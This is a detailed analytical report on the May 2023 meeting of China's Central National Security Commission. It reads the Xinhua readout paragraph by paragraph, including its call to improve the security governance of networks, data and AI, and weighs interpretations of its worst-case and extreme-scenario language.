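# The May 2023 meeting of China's Central National Security Commission and its line on AI security

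## The Commission, its security doctrine and the climate of early 2023

On 30 May 2023 Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and president of China, chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the party body that coordinates national security work across party and state. It was the Commission's first announced meeting since the party congress of October 2022, at which Xi began a third five-year term as party leader. Xinhua, the official news agency, released a summary the same day. It contains a call to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios and, two paragraphs later, a call to improve the security governance of networks, data and artificial intelligence. The party has not published Xi's full speech or the documents the Commission adopted, so readers have to infer what the leadership meant from the summary, other party texts with similar wording,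 and what officials did afterwards.

### The Commission

Chinese officials began to discuss a single body for national security after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, according to Blanchette's *The Edge of an Abyss* (2022), and in 2000 the party set up a National Security Leading Small Group. The group met ad hoc and had no permanent staff, according to Wuthnow's testimony to a commission of the US Congress, *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* (2022). In November 2013, a year after Xi took over the party, its Central Committee decided to create a full commission. Xi's reasons, as reported in Xinhua's *Xi Jinping to lead national security commission* (2014), were that risks of every kind were growing, the existing system could not cope with them, and security work needed a powerful platform to coordinate it.

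On 24 January 2014 the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, named Xi as head of the Commission. The decision made the Commission answerable to the Politburo and its Standing Committee, the party's few most senior leaders, and gave it the job of "making overall plans and coordinating major issues and major work concerning national security". Some Chinese scholars had wanted to place it under the State Council, China's cabinet, and warned of drawbacks when the party takes over government work. Blanchette, who cites them, sees the outcome as another transfer of authority from government to party. Asia Society's *Security* (2024) adds that Xi also wanted to take the security apparatus away from rivals. The party put its former security chief, Zhou Yongkang, under investigation in late 2013, and he received a life sentence in 2015.

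The Commission first convened on 15 April 2014. The next meeting that the party announced was on 17 April 2018, and in between some US analysts concluded that the body had "gone dark". According to Wuthnow, however, the Commission meets regularly, draws its staff from civilian and military agencies, and usually does not publicise its meetings. If he is right, the lack of announcements is weak evidence that it was inactive, and publicising the May 2023 meeting was a deliberate choice.

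Asia Society calls the Central National Security Commission "opaque even by Beijing's standards". Much about it remains undisclosed, including its full membership, internal structure, staff size and decision-making process. Outside analysts think about half the Politburo belongs to it, along with most of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

The lower levels are easier to observe. Party committees in provinces, prefectures, cities and counties have national security commissions, each led by the local party secretary and staffed by the local party office. Wuthnow gathered from local party and government sources that these commissions meet two or three times a year, go over decisions from above, and hear reports on subjects as ordinary as food security and public health. Blanchette found that they have other duties on paper, including local propaganda campaigns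 and work on a "national security risk monitoring and early warning system". The central Commission adopted a document on that system in May 2023, and such decisions can create work for officials down to the county level.

The Chinese text of the summary, which appears in full in China Youth Daily's *加快推进国家安全体系和能力现代化 以新安全格局保障新发展格局* (2023), names three vice-chairs under Xi. Li Qiang is the premier. Zhao Leji heads the National People's Congress, the legislature, and ran the party's anti-corruption commission from 2017 to 2022. Cai Qi directs the General Office, the party leadership's secretariat. Greitens (2023) notes in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress* that the Commission previously had two vice-chairs. She could not tell whether Cai also headed the Commission's own office, a post the General Office director had held in the past. A year later, Asia Society listed the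 General Office director as holding that post, which would mean Cai.

### The comprehensive national security concept

Xi used the first meeting, in April 2014, to announce the doctrine of the comprehensive national security concept (总体国家安全观), also translated as "holistic" or "overall". It treats politics, the economy, technology, society and defence as one field of security. The official English text of the speech, in Xi's *A Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025), lists eleven kinds of security: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, science and technology, information, ecological, resource and nuclear. Xi's report to the October 2022 congress, in the English version from the Beijing Municipal Government (2022), adds financial, data, biological, space and maritime security.

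The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) makes such growth easy because it means both "security" and "safety". China Daily's bilingual article on the 2018 meeting, *习近平:全面贯彻落实总体国家安全观 开创新时代国家安全工作新局面* (2018), translates the same term as "political safety" in one passage and "political security" in another. The national security section of the 2022 congress report covers foreign sanctions, hostile forces, workplace accidents and the supervision of food and medicines, subjects that an English-speaking official would probably assign to different departments.

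Xi's formula does not treat the fields equally: it makes the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and economic security the foundation. Greitens defines political security as the protection of the socialist system, party leadership, and the authority of the Central Committee with Xi at its core. Blanchette would simply call it the security of the Chinese Communist Party. He cites, among other evidence, an article on a website of the party's Organization Department that compares political security to the heart, saying that once the heart stops, even the strongest body loses its vitality.

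Blanchette thinks this order in effect puts the party as an organisation above the well-being of the Chinese people. In the 2018 account, Xi treats the two as inseparable. He spoke of an "organic unity" of the people's security, political security and the national interest, and named the party's long-term rule together with people living and working in contentment. The disagreement is over whether party rule and public welfare can conflict, and the doctrine contains no guidance for officials in cases where they do.

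The doctrine covers ideology as much as military defense. Blanchette quotes Xi as saying that "the disintegration of a regime often begins in the realm of ideology," and party theorists write at length about hostile values entering from abroad. The doctrine is also strongly preventive. Greitens connects it to Xi's praise for the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method of enlisting residents to spot and settle disputes before they spread beyond the village. The repeated calls for monitoring and early warning have the same preventive aim.

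### Development and security

For decades after the reforms of the late 1970s, the party put economic growth first. In his 2014 speech, Xi asked for attention to both development and security, calling development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. In January 2016 he told provincial officials that nothing was possible without security and stability. In 2018 he called development and security "two big matters" that officials had to manage together. In March 2023 he told the National People's Congress that "security is the foundation of development and stability is the prerequisite for prosperity", reversing his 2014 description of development as the foundation of security.

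Blanchette concluded in 2022 that security now took precedence, though he added that growth still mattered to the party as the basis of national power. Greitens is a little more cautious, finding security "increasingly ascendant" but noting that leaders speak of security and development as equally important. The wording alone would not settle whether security comes first, since the 2014 speech already made it a precondition and Xi has never dropped the language of balance. As late as September 2026, the state-run China Daily (2026) ran a report on a push for public order under the headline *Xi calls for balancing nation's development, security*.

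A slogan about integrating development and security leaves most choices open, so officials' actions are better evidence of how they balance the two. Greitens points to pressure on foreign firms in 2023, which reportedly came from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, rather than the economic regulators. It risked driving away companies that the party had long thought necessary for growth. She also writes that local officials can measure growth but have no clear way to measure "protecting national security" and few tools for doing it. Different agencies are likely to balance the two differently, each according to its own mission.

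### Readouts and set phrases

After party leaders meet behind closed doors, Xinhua usually releases an official summary, called a readout, which newspapers reprint. Who drafts and clears the text is not public. The May 2023 readout has eight short paragraphs covering who chaired and attended, what Xi stressed, what "the meeting" pointed out or stressed, and what the Commission adopted. Attributing statements to "the meeting" presents them as a collective position and hides who proposed what. Xinhua also published a shorter English version, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023).

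Specialists read a readout for set phrases (提法, *tifa*), party wordings that officials repeat exactly. The first use of a phrase, a change in it or its disappearance can be a policy signal. Greitens traces the early use of one such phrase, the "new national security pattern". In November 2021 the Politburo approved a National Security Strategy for 2021–25, whose text is secret, and the announcement included a reference to speeding up the new pattern. The following year a researcher at a think-tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security published an article on why China needed it. The October 2022 congress report linked it to the "new development pattern", Xi's programme for making the economy less dependent on the outside world. In April 2023 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, used the phrase in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. By 30 May it was in the readout's headline,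 which was about safeguarding the new development pattern with the new security pattern.

According to Greitens, outsiders cannot read the strategy, so the phrase is one of the few public clues to its contents. Translation can make that clue less clear. The Chinese headline uses the same word, *geju* (格局), in both halves of the phrase, but Xinhua's English version has a "pattern" of development and an "architecture" of security. Greitens says the reason for the difference is unclear.

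Xi's 2014 formula named military, cultural and public security as supports for the whole structure, and the 2022 report added "technological" to them. The readouts of 2018 and 2023 each list tasks for national security officials, and both put political security first. The next item in 2018 was building sound security institutions. In 2023 it was the security governance of networks, data and AI, which had no counterpart in the 2018 list. The comparison shows that this item was new to the agenda and roughly where it ranked, but not which dangers the drafters had in mind.

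Readouts also contain no record of disagreement, no budgets, and usually no definitions. Even the list of adopted documents is incomplete in the May 2023 readout, which gives two titles followed by "and other documents". An alarmed tone is a poor guide by itself, because official statements on security routinely contain warnings, and a reader has to judge whether a given warning is stronger than usual. In 2014 Xi called on the party to stay alert to danger in times of peace, and in a speech of February 2017 he asked for "plans in place for worst-case scenarios".

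Still, these texts can signal later policy. The 2022 congress report mentioned risk monitoring and public communication about national security only briefly. Seven months later the Commission adopted documents on early warning and on national security education. Greitens takes this continuity as a sign that Xi's language works as a roadmap for policy. In the summer of 2023 the Ministry of State Security opened an account on the social media platform WeChat and began to publicise espionage cases, which she thinks may be a result of the education document. The link is uncertain because the document is unpublished, but later events like these help to check whether such texts shape policy.

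### The climate in 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 congress report gave national security its own section for the first time. Greitens cites a count of 91 mentions of "security" across the report. The section describes national security as "the bedrock of national rejuvenation", calls for stronger mechanisms against foreign sanctions and interference, and promises a hard line on infiltration and subversion by "hostile forces". A month later, what Asia Society describes as mass protests broke out against the zero-COVID policy.

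Promotions at the congress also suggested an emphasis on security. Chen Wenqing, then minister of state security, entered the Politburo. He was the first Chinese spy chief to do so, according to the analyst Alex Joske, quoted in Axios' *Xi's new inner circle emphasizes security and loyalty* (2022). In *New Leaders in “National” Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, Greitens (2023) counted 15 newcomers to the Politburo and the Central Secretariat, at least ten of whom had experience in military or security work, which she defined broadly to include careers in the defence industry.

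In April 2023 the legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law for the first time since passing it in 2014, and the changes took effect on 1 July. CNA's *Intersections* (2023), a digest from a US research organisation, summarises the changes from press reports. Investigators gained wider access to data, electronic equipment and information on personal property, as well as the power to stop people from crossing the border. The revised law counts cyberattacks as espionage. It also protects documents and data "relating to national security and interests" in the same way as state secrets, but outsiders cannot tell exactly what that category covers. Press reports said it might include research on the Chinese economy or on COVID-19 deaths.

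Foreign firms were already under pressure that spring. Chinese authorities raided Mintz, a US company that runs background checks on businesses, imposed a record fine on the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, and detained an executive of a Japanese pharmaceutical company. In March the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, opened a security investigation into the US chipmaker Micron.

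Relations with Washington were also bad in early 2023. In February a Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed the continental United States, passing over an air force base in Montana, before the US military shot it down off the East Coast. The US Commerce Department then restricted exports to six Chinese aerospace and technology entities, adding to American rules that already limited Chinese access to high-end chips. China placed new sanctions on the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. In April the US treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, complained of a "recent uptick in coercive actions targeting US firms".

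The *Financial Times*, as summarised by CNA, suggested that Beijing was putting pressure on companies to signal its displeasure at technological and economic restrictions. The targets were American, British and Japanese, which fits that explanation. Greitens sees the campaign as part of the security doctrine, with the party accepting economic costs for tighter control. The Micron investigation looks most like retaliation. A broader spy law and a campaign under the intelligence service are harder to explain as retaliation, since they would outlast any single dispute with Washington. Beijing may well have had both motives.

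Chen Yixin, the minister who had promoted the "new security pattern" in *Qiushi*, oversaw the scrutiny of foreign business. In mid-May 2023, about two weeks before the Commission met, he spoke at the Central Party School, where the party trains its senior officials. In early June, the school's newspaper published a commentary based on the speech. The commentary urged officials to study the new Counter-Espionage Law and, in Greitens's translation, to "enhance our capacity to shape state/national security with legal tools".

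## What the readout says, paragraph by paragraph

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the meeting on the afternoon of 30 May is only about 750 characters long. It circulated well beyond the security agencies. In June, for example, a railway vocational college in Hebei reprinted all eight paragraphs word for word in a bulletin from its propaganda department.

### Xi's opening remarks and the attendance

The first paragraph is the only one that attributes anything to Xi. It gives his titles, then condenses his "important speech" into six demands. Officials should carry out the "spirit" of the 2022 congress, understand the "complex and severe" security situation and grasp major security issues correctly. They should also speed up the modernisation of the national security system and its capabilities, safeguard the new development pattern with the new security pattern, and break new ground in security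 work. The headline repeats the demands about modernisation and the two patterns, so the party presumably most wanted readers to remember those. The paragraph does not mention technology.

The second paragraph records that the three vice-chairs attended. Greitens noticed that Ding Xuexiang, who had directed the Commission's office, was not among them. One of the three, Cai Qi, had worked in that office from 2014 to 2016. Bishop (2023) wrote in *National Security Commission meets; Politburo study session on education*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese politics, that it was "quite likely" that Cai now ran the office.

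The eighth and last paragraph covers the other attendees. The Commission's standing members and ordinary members were present, and senior officials from "relevant departments" of the party and state attended as non-members. The paragraph doesn't name any of them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the internet regulator, which had published draft rules for generative AI the month before, was represented.

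### The Commission's record

In the third paragraph, "the meeting" gives an entirely favourable review of the Commission's work so far. According to this review, the Commission had kept up the "spirit of struggle" (斗争精神), a party term for readiness to confront opponents and hardship. It had also upheld and developed the comprehensive national security concept and improved the leadership, legal, strategic and policy systems for security. The mechanism for coordinating security work was running effectively, and the security apparatus of local party committees now "basically" covered the whole country.

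The claim about local coverage is the easiest to check, and it fits what outside researchers had found about commissions at every level down to the county. The journalist William Zheng later reported that at least four provincial and municipal commissions announced meetings in May and early June 2024, which he describes as rare. Their readouts were brief and mentioned no specific events or targets. The announcements show that the local bodies exist and meet, but they help little in judging whether the coordination works as well as the Commission claimed.

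### The worsening situation and the worst-case sentence

The fourth paragraph is the longest. It opens by saying that the security problems "we" face have clearly become more complex and difficult. The next sentence addresses the "national security front" (国家安全战线), a military metaphor for everyone who works in the field. It tells them to have strategic self-confidence, be certain of victory and fully recognise their own advantages and favourable conditions.

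The readout then turns to the worst case. Officials must keep to bottom-line thinking and extreme-scenario thinking and prepare for major tests, which CNN translates as "high winds and rough waves, and even perilous, stormy seas". This sentence mentions no country, territory or technology. A Chinese reader reaches it just after reading that the country is in a strong position, so it sounds more like a call to be ready than an announcement of impending disaster.

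The audience is also narrower than some reports suggested. The Chinese paragraph is about people whose job is security, and it contains no instructions for the public. *China facing more complex security challenges — President Xi warns* (2023), from the Indian news agency PTI, reported that Xi warned "citizens" to prepare for the worst.

The paragraph ends with advice on modernising the security system. Officials should build it for *shizhan shiyong* (实战实用) and pay more attention to efficient coordination, legal thinking, technology and the grassroots. *Shizhan* literally means "actual combat", and PTI quoted a translation in which the security system must "be prepared for actual combat". But Chinese police and other agencies also use the word for real operations, as opposed to drills and paperwork. That sense is more likely here, since the same sentence also covers law and grassroots work.

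### The "new security pattern"

The fifth paragraph returns to the slogan in the headline and adds instructions. It says China should actively shape an external security environment "favourable to us", stay secure while opening to the world, and integrate development and security more deeply. Officials should change how they protect national security, using new theory, better deployment of forces and more technology. The word translated as "forces" (力量) can mean personnel and agencies as well as troops.

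The paragraph's last sentence is about how officials should respond to a "risk complex" (风险综合体), which most likely means several risks that feed into one another. The prescribed response is real-time monitoring, timely warnings and "combination punches", meaning several measures at once.

The fourth and fifth paragraphs both use the phrase *keji funeng* (科技赋能), roughly "empowerment through science and technology", to present technology as a tool for the security agencies. Neither mentions AI, but AI was surely among the tools officials already had. Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) noted the near-blanket use of facial, voice and gait recognition to identify people whom the authorities considered threatening. The leadership that was about to call for better governance of AI was also asking its security services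 to use more technology. The readout contains nothing on how to reconcile the two if they conflict.

### The five tasks

The sixth paragraph begins with a reminder that security work must carry out the decisions of the 2022 congress. It then lists five tasks that officials should "earnestly" do well:

1. Safeguard political security (维护政治安全).
2. Raise the level of security governance of networks, data and AI (提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平).
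3. Speed up the building of a national security risk monitoring and early-warning system (加快建设国家安全风险监测预警体系).
4. Advance the rule of law in national security (推进国家安全法治建设).
5. Strengthen national security education (加强国家安全教育).

The verbs all describe maintaining or improving something that already exists. Officials can only raise, speed up, advance or strengthen what they already have in some form, and safeguarding political security means keeping it as it is. The AI line, as worded, is an instruction to improve existing governance. It does not set up a new agency or programme or mention any particular danger from AI.

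The list also ends with *deng fangmian gongzuo* (等方面工作), "and work in other such areas", so a subject's absence does not prove that the Commission ignored it.

Zheng says Xi focused the meeting on regime stability. The first task supports that reading only weakly, because the party's doctrine routinely puts political security first. Most of the readout is about building up the security system itself. Early warning appears in three paragraphs, as a method in the fifth, a task in the sixth and the subject of a document in the seventh. AI appears once, in a sixteen-character phrase that also covers networks and data. A short item can still be urgent, but nothing in the text suggests that AI dominated the discussion.

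A paragraph on the new security pattern also separates the worst-case sentence from the AI line, and no wording links them, although a short news report can make them look closer. The worst-case sentence covers security work in general, so it applies to AI as it does to food supplies or finance. Reading it as an instruction to prepare for extreme scenarios caused by AI goes beyond the text.

### The adopted documents

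According to the seventh paragraph, the Commission deliberated on and adopted two documents with published titles: the *Opinions on Speeding Up the Building of a National Security Risk Monitoring and Early-Warning System* and the *Opinions on Comprehensively Strengthening National Security Education*. "Opinions" (意见) are a standard type of Chinese official document that gives policy guidance to lower levels.

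These titles match the third and fifth tasks almost word for word. The readout names no document for the tasks on political security, AI and law, but it adds *deng wenjian* (等文件), "and other documents", after the two titles. Chinese writers sometimes use *deng* to close a complete list, usually with a number after it, as in "these two documents". The readout gives no number, so the Commission probably adopted at least one more document.

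The readout therefore neither shows nor rules out an unnamed document on AI. The missing document could just as well deal with political security, law, or something outside the five tasks. The decision to leave it unnamed also reveals little. The party had an obvious reason to publicise a document on public education, and it might keep quiet about others because they were secret or because they were minor. A convincing case for an AI document would need separate evidence, such as a later official text that cites it.

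Little more is known about the two named documents. The party newspaper Global Times printed Xinhua's English report shortly before one o'clock the next morning, with comments from Chinese observers. They thought the early-warning system would cover fields "such as financial security, energy security and military security", and would allow real-time monitoring and evaluation. Li Wei of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think-tank affiliated with the security ministry, wanted security education to reach further into daily life, for example through school textbooks. The observers did not mention AI among their examples, though the list was plainly not meant to be complete. The article gives no sign that any of them had read the documents, and with only hours to respond they may have been working from the titles.

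### Xi or "the meeting"

The readout attributes everything in its third to sixth paragraphs to the meeting. The third and fifth begin with "the meeting pointed out" (会议指出), and the fourth and sixth with "the meeting stressed" (会议强调). Both the worst-case sentence and the AI line therefore come under "stressed", but the two verbs alternate so regularly that this is probably a matter of style, not a sign of extra weight.

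Many reports still attributed the words to Xi. CNN printed the worst-case sentence as a direct quotation from him and later reported that he had called for better management of data and AI security. AFP's *China's Xi, officials call for tighter controls over AI* (2023) split the fourth paragraph, attributing the words about a worsening situation to Xi and those about storms to the readout. Chinascope's *Xi Jinping* (2023), a summary of a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency, puts Xi's name beside the high winds in its headline but attributes the sentence to the meeting in its text. Bishop quoted the sentence as the readout's wording, and the Global Times article also attributed the words to "the meeting".

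Caixin, a business news outlet in mainland China, also attributes statements from the meeting to Xi, as foreign sources do. *Xi Calls China’s National Security Situation Complex and Grave* (2023) cites the state broadcaster CCTV for Xi saying that security problems had become much more complex, and credits him with the remark about confidence in victory. Both statements come from the readout's fourth paragraph. If a mainland outlet could attribute them to Xi while citing state television, people in China probably did not see much difference between his views and the meeting's.

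Xi chaired the meeting and gave its main speech, so its conclusions very likely follow what he said there, and Xinhua would be very unlikely to publish a collective position that he opposed. There is less basis for quoting the worst-case sentence as Xi's own words, because the speech is unpublished and he may have put it differently or left it to someone else. The safest description of the AI line is that the Commission adopted it as a task under Xi's chairmanship.

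Reports of the corresponding meeting in April 2018, the first of the previous term, attributed more to Xi personally. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping claims progress on national security in meeting of secretive commission* presented the favourable account of the Commission's record as Xi's own claim. *Xi sets out goals for a new era of national security*, from the Shanghai news site SHINE, likewise has Xi himself calling for stronger party leadership over security. The 2023 readout instead attributes the account of the record to "the meeting". The reason for the change is unknown. It could be a new drafting convention, and it is not enough to conclude that Xi was less committed to the tasks on the 2023 list.

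### The English versions

Xinhua published its English version the same evening. A copy on China Daily's Hong Kong site, Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security* (2023), is time-stamped 20:32. The English version leaves out a good deal of the Chinese original, which Bishop found "longer and more interesting" and translated in full for his subscribers.

| Paragraph of the Chinese readout | Missing from Xinhua's English version |
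|---|---|
| 1. Xi's speech | The "spirit" of the 2022 congress |
| 3. The Commission's record | The spirit of struggle; the comprehensive national security concept; the legal, strategic and policy systems; coordination and local coverage |
| 4. The worsening situation | Confidence in victory and China's advantages; practical use, legal thinking, technology and the grassroots |
| 5. The new security pattern | New theory, deployment of forces and technology; the "risk complex", real-time monitoring and combination punches |
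| 6. The five tasks | The congress's decisions; the tasks on law and education |
| 7. The adopted documents | "And other documents" |
| 8. Other participants | The whole paragraph |

Some of these cuts only save space, but others change the impression. The English version keeps the reference to storms but drops the sentence about confidence, so it is gloomier than the Chinese. It also drops both references to technology as a tool for security work, so AI appears only as something to bring under control.

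Xinhua's English version also restructures the list of tasks. It puts political security and "internet data and artificial intelligence" in one sentence and early warning in the next. In the Chinese, AI is one of five parallel items and is no more closely linked to political security than law or education is. Joining the two in English makes it easier to read the AI line as a measure to protect party rule. That reading may be right, but the English sentence structure is not good evidence for it.

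The English version mentions "a document" on early warning and "another one" on "public communication regarding national security". The Chinese word translated as "public communication" is *jiaoyu* (教育), the ordinary term for education. Someone reading only the English would also conclude that the Commission adopted exactly two documents and would have no reason to suspect a third.

Some international news reports also used an English wording that differs from Xinhua's. *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023), an early Associated Press report, quoted the AI line from Xinhua's English version. A later Associated Press version also has a passage, credited to Xinhua, in which the "complexity and severity" of security problems "have increased dramatically". Xinhua's English text instead has "considerably more complex and much more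 difficult to be resolved". AFP used the same alternative wording on 31 May, along with "network data" where Xinhua had "internet data". PTI quoted more of it the next day, including the phrase about actual combat, and introduced the two adopted texts with "documents including".

The three agencies' English is identical, so they must have drawn on a common translation. It follows the Chinese closely and includes the sentence on confidence that Xinhua's English version left out, so it comes from the full Chinese readout. It is unclear who translated it. All three agencies credit Xinhua, which may have issued a second, longer English report, or they may have used another outlet's translation and credited Xinhua as the original publisher. State media did publish other English accounts. For instance, Newsgd's *Xi highlights key national security tasks* begins differently from Xinhua's version,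 though its opening does not match the agencies' wording either.

CNN used another translation, plausibly based on Bishop's. Its version of the worst-case sentence starts almost exactly like his, with "bottom-line thinking" and "worst-case-scenario thinking", and the same article quotes his newsletter.

The news agencies' wording conveys the general content reliably but is too loose for close reading. In the Chinese, security problems have "clearly" (明显) increased, so "dramatically" is too strong. *Jianju* (艰巨) describes a task that is hard to carry out, so "difficulty" is closer than "severity". The later Associated Press report also loses part of the meaning by shortening a phrase. It has Xi saying that China needs a "new pattern of development with a new security architecture", but the Chinese phrase is about using the new security architecture to protect the new pattern of development.

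The same report could mislead readers more seriously about AI. It quotes Beijing Youth Daily as saying that the meeting reinforced the need to assess AI's potential risks and to "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI". No such sentence appears in the readout's eight paragraphs. The newspaper may have been using other party language to explain the AI line, but the Commission's published position on AI consists only of the second task.

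## The call to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios

Xi had used most of the wording of the worst-case sentence for years, including "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维, *dixian siwei*) and the image of a storm. Only "extreme-scenario thinking" (极限思维, *jixian siwei*) may have been new, and much of the debate about the sentence is over what it added.

### Where the wording comes from

Bottom-line thinking was a common party term long before 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Kewalramani (2024), who studies China at the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think-tank, cites an April 2013 Reuters headline about the government's emphasis on it in financial policy. Goodrich (2024), in *China's Evolving Fortress Economy*, found that Xi used the term in 2014 and more than half a dozen times from 2015 to 2019. By August 2020, according to China Policy's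 *baseline thinking*, the pro-Xi commentator Zhang Weiwei was presenting it as inherited from Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping.

In January 2019 the party held a seminar for provincial and ministerial leaders on bottom-line thinking and major risks. CSIS, a Washington think tank, translated the official summary of Xi's speech there as *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. The translation's introduction describes his view of China's overall situation as optimistic. Hunan Daily (2021) quotes him telling officials of the same rank in January 2021 to keep to bottom-line thinking and be ready at any time for a more complex and difficult situation.

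In one passage, the English text of the October 2022 party congress report calls on the party to prepare for worst-case scenarios and to withstand "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms". Xinhua repeated the quoted phrase in its account of the Commission's meeting seven months later.

Xi had already used the strongest part of the image in a 2019 speech at the Central Party School. Goodrich quotes him warning that China might meet "unimaginable and perilous situations", but the Chinese in Goodrich's footnote is more vivid. It refers to unimaginable *jingtao hailang* (惊涛骇浪), the same "stormy seas" that end the list in the 2023 readout. Goodrich dates the speech to January, but the Xinhua report he cites is from 3 September.

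The congress report already contained everything in the sentence except the extreme-scenario thinking. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's New Measures for Control, Mobilization, and Resilience* (2024) states that Xi first mentioned extreme-scenario thinking at the May 2023 meeting. Kewalramani more cautiously writes only that the term "gained greater currency" afterwards, which leaves room for earlier uses. A first use is hard to prove because much of what Xi tells officials stays unpublished for years. In August 2020, for example, the party's history institute issued a compendium of 404 passages by Xi on risks and emergencies, and according to its preface, many of them had not been made public before.

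The concern with extremes predates the May 2023 meeting. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Xi said that China needed a domestic supply system that could keep the economy running in "extreme situations" (极端情况, *jiduan qingkuang*). Goodrich identifies this as Xi's first use of that phrase. The Commission used a different Chinese word for "extreme", but the idea is similar. At most, the Commission turned an existing worry about extremes into a rule of thinking for the whole security apparatus.

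### What extreme-scenario thinking adds

In Xinhua's English version, officials are to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios", which suggests two lists of possible disasters. The Chinese text refers instead to two ways of thinking (思维, *siwei*). Kewalramani similarly distinguishes them from the "black swans" and "gray rhinos" in Xi's other warnings. A black swan is an improbable event with severe effects, and a gray rhino is a large and likely danger that people have neglected. The two ways of thinking are methods of planning for such events.

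Kewalramani compared the explanations that Chinese writers published after the meeting and drew up a list of contrasts. The main ones are these:

| | Bottom-line thinking | Extreme-scenario thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A minimum standard that must hold | A problem pushed to its most extreme state |
| Type of risk | Predictable | Unforeseeable |
| Main effort | Preparation and prevention | Response once the problem has occurred |
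| Question for the planner | What should I do? | Also, what will the other side do? |

Electricity is one of his examples of a bottom line. China had serious power shortages in 2021 while it was moving towards renewable energy, and officials have repeatedly described a safe supply of electricity as the bottom line for the new power system. They could experiment with the system as long as the supply held. A planner preparing for an extreme scenario would assume that a large region had already lost power, and then work out which services to keep running and how to restart the grid.

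Chinese writers do not always separate the two methods this sharply. Goodrich explains bottom-line thinking as understanding what the nation needs "under the most extreme situations". In *The Value and Significance of Bottom-Line Thinking Amidst Profound Changes*, a December 2024 essay on a Marxist research website at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a leading state research institution, Meng Xiaodong applies extreme-scenario thinking to floods and earthquakes. Meng recommends higher construction standards and spare capacity, which have to be in place before a disaster, so the line between prevention and response is not firm. The clearer change is in severity, since a planner who follows both instructions must also prepare for outcomes worse than the worst one that seems likely.

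The question about the other side has drawn the most attention abroad. According to Kewalramani, it turns extreme-scenario thinking into a kind of crisis simulation, in which planners also consider how an opponent would react to a Chinese move. He infers that Xi's use of the term reflects both a greater sense of threat and a wish to use the military "proactively" to deter opponents and gain favourable outcomes. Drawing on his testimony, the US commission wrote that such a Chinese move could plausibly be an attack on Taiwan.

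That inference depends a good deal on who was writing. One of Kewalramani's sources is a July 2023 article in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and a writer addressing soldiers would naturally apply a new party phrase to fighting. Other commentators wrote for a different audience. A September 2023 article in *China Youth Daily* complained that a long peace had left officials with "soft bone disease" and recommended extreme-scenario thinking to toughen them. All these articles came out after the readout, so they are better evidence of how the party's writers used the phrase than of what the Commission meant by it.

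### The war reading

The most explicit link to war came from Jin Canrong, a Chinese academic at Renmin University in Beijing. On 4 June 2023, five days after the meeting, he told the Global Times that "worst-case" referred to challenges such as a massive geopolitical crisis or another global financial crisis. "Extreme-case", he said, "means the danger of war", and Taiwan was the issue most likely to cause one. Jin said Donald Trump might return to the White House and use Taiwan to provoke China, while Lai Ching-te, whom he called a radical secessionist, might win the island's election. Together they could force Beijing to settle the Taiwan question once and for all. Both men won their elections in 2024.

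Jin matched each English phrase to a type of event, although the Chinese terms refer to ways of thinking. Nothing in the article suggests that he had seen Xi's speech or was speaking for the Commission. His advice was less warlike than his definition, as he wanted China to prevent such scenarios by building friendly ties and trust. The article pointed to recent and planned visits by American executives such as Elon Musk. Unnamed analysts added that the danger of war in the near future was still unclear.

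The same article presents Li Wei, the security expert at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), as echoing Jin's view. Li said officials should apply worst-case and extreme-case thinking to the South China Sea and Taiwan. But the newspaper had printed almost the same remark in its first report on the meeting, four days before it published Jin's comments, which it said he made "on Sunday". Li therefore wasn't responding to Jin, and he doesn't equate "extreme" with war in either article. He also mentioned terrorism, unilateralism and trade protectionism among China's challenges. His recommendation supports a focus on Taiwan more than it supports Jin's definition.

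*The Wall Street Journal* also interpreted Xi's call as preparation for conflict. Its 12 June report was headlined "Xi Prepares China for 'Extreme' Scenarios, Including Conflict with the West". China Economic Review's *Xi urges China to prepare for 'extreme' scenarios* summarises the newspaper's view that Xi was trying to "gird China for conflict" even as Beijing and Washington moved towards restoring high-level talks, and that his wording implied tensions might escalate. The suggestion of possible escalation is milder than the headline, but it still treats Xi's call as being about rivalry with the United States.

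Later that year, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2023) interpreted "worst-case" and "extreme" more broadly, as implying worse relations with Washington, economic damage from sanctions and export controls, and stronger strategic rivalry, up to a possible war over Taiwan. It cited Jin on the possibility of war, so the report and his interview are not independent evidence. It also quoted a translation containing the doubtful phrase "actual combat".

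The US commission had better evidence that China was preparing for a possible war, but most of it came from outside the readout. In November 2022 Xi told the armed forces to direct all their work towards warfare, and in July 2023 he repeated the call to prepare for war at the command responsible for the Taiwan Strait. China revised its conscription law so that retired soldiers could re-enlist, opened new mobilisation offices, and upgraded air-raid shelters and at least one "wartime emergency hospital" in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan. The US commission called these steps "preliminary but limited". They make it likely that the leadership was considering war among other dangers. Xi spoke about war quite directly when he addressed soldiers, whereas the Commission's sentence was for everyone in security work and did not mention war.

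In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found no evidence that China was preparing for an imminent war. Beijing's language about Taiwan and the United States had not reached the level seen before China's past conflicts. But the commission judged China considerably readier for war than five years earlier. Both findings are consistent with its reading of 2023, which was about a possible war rather than a planned one.

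### "Extreme circumstances" a week later

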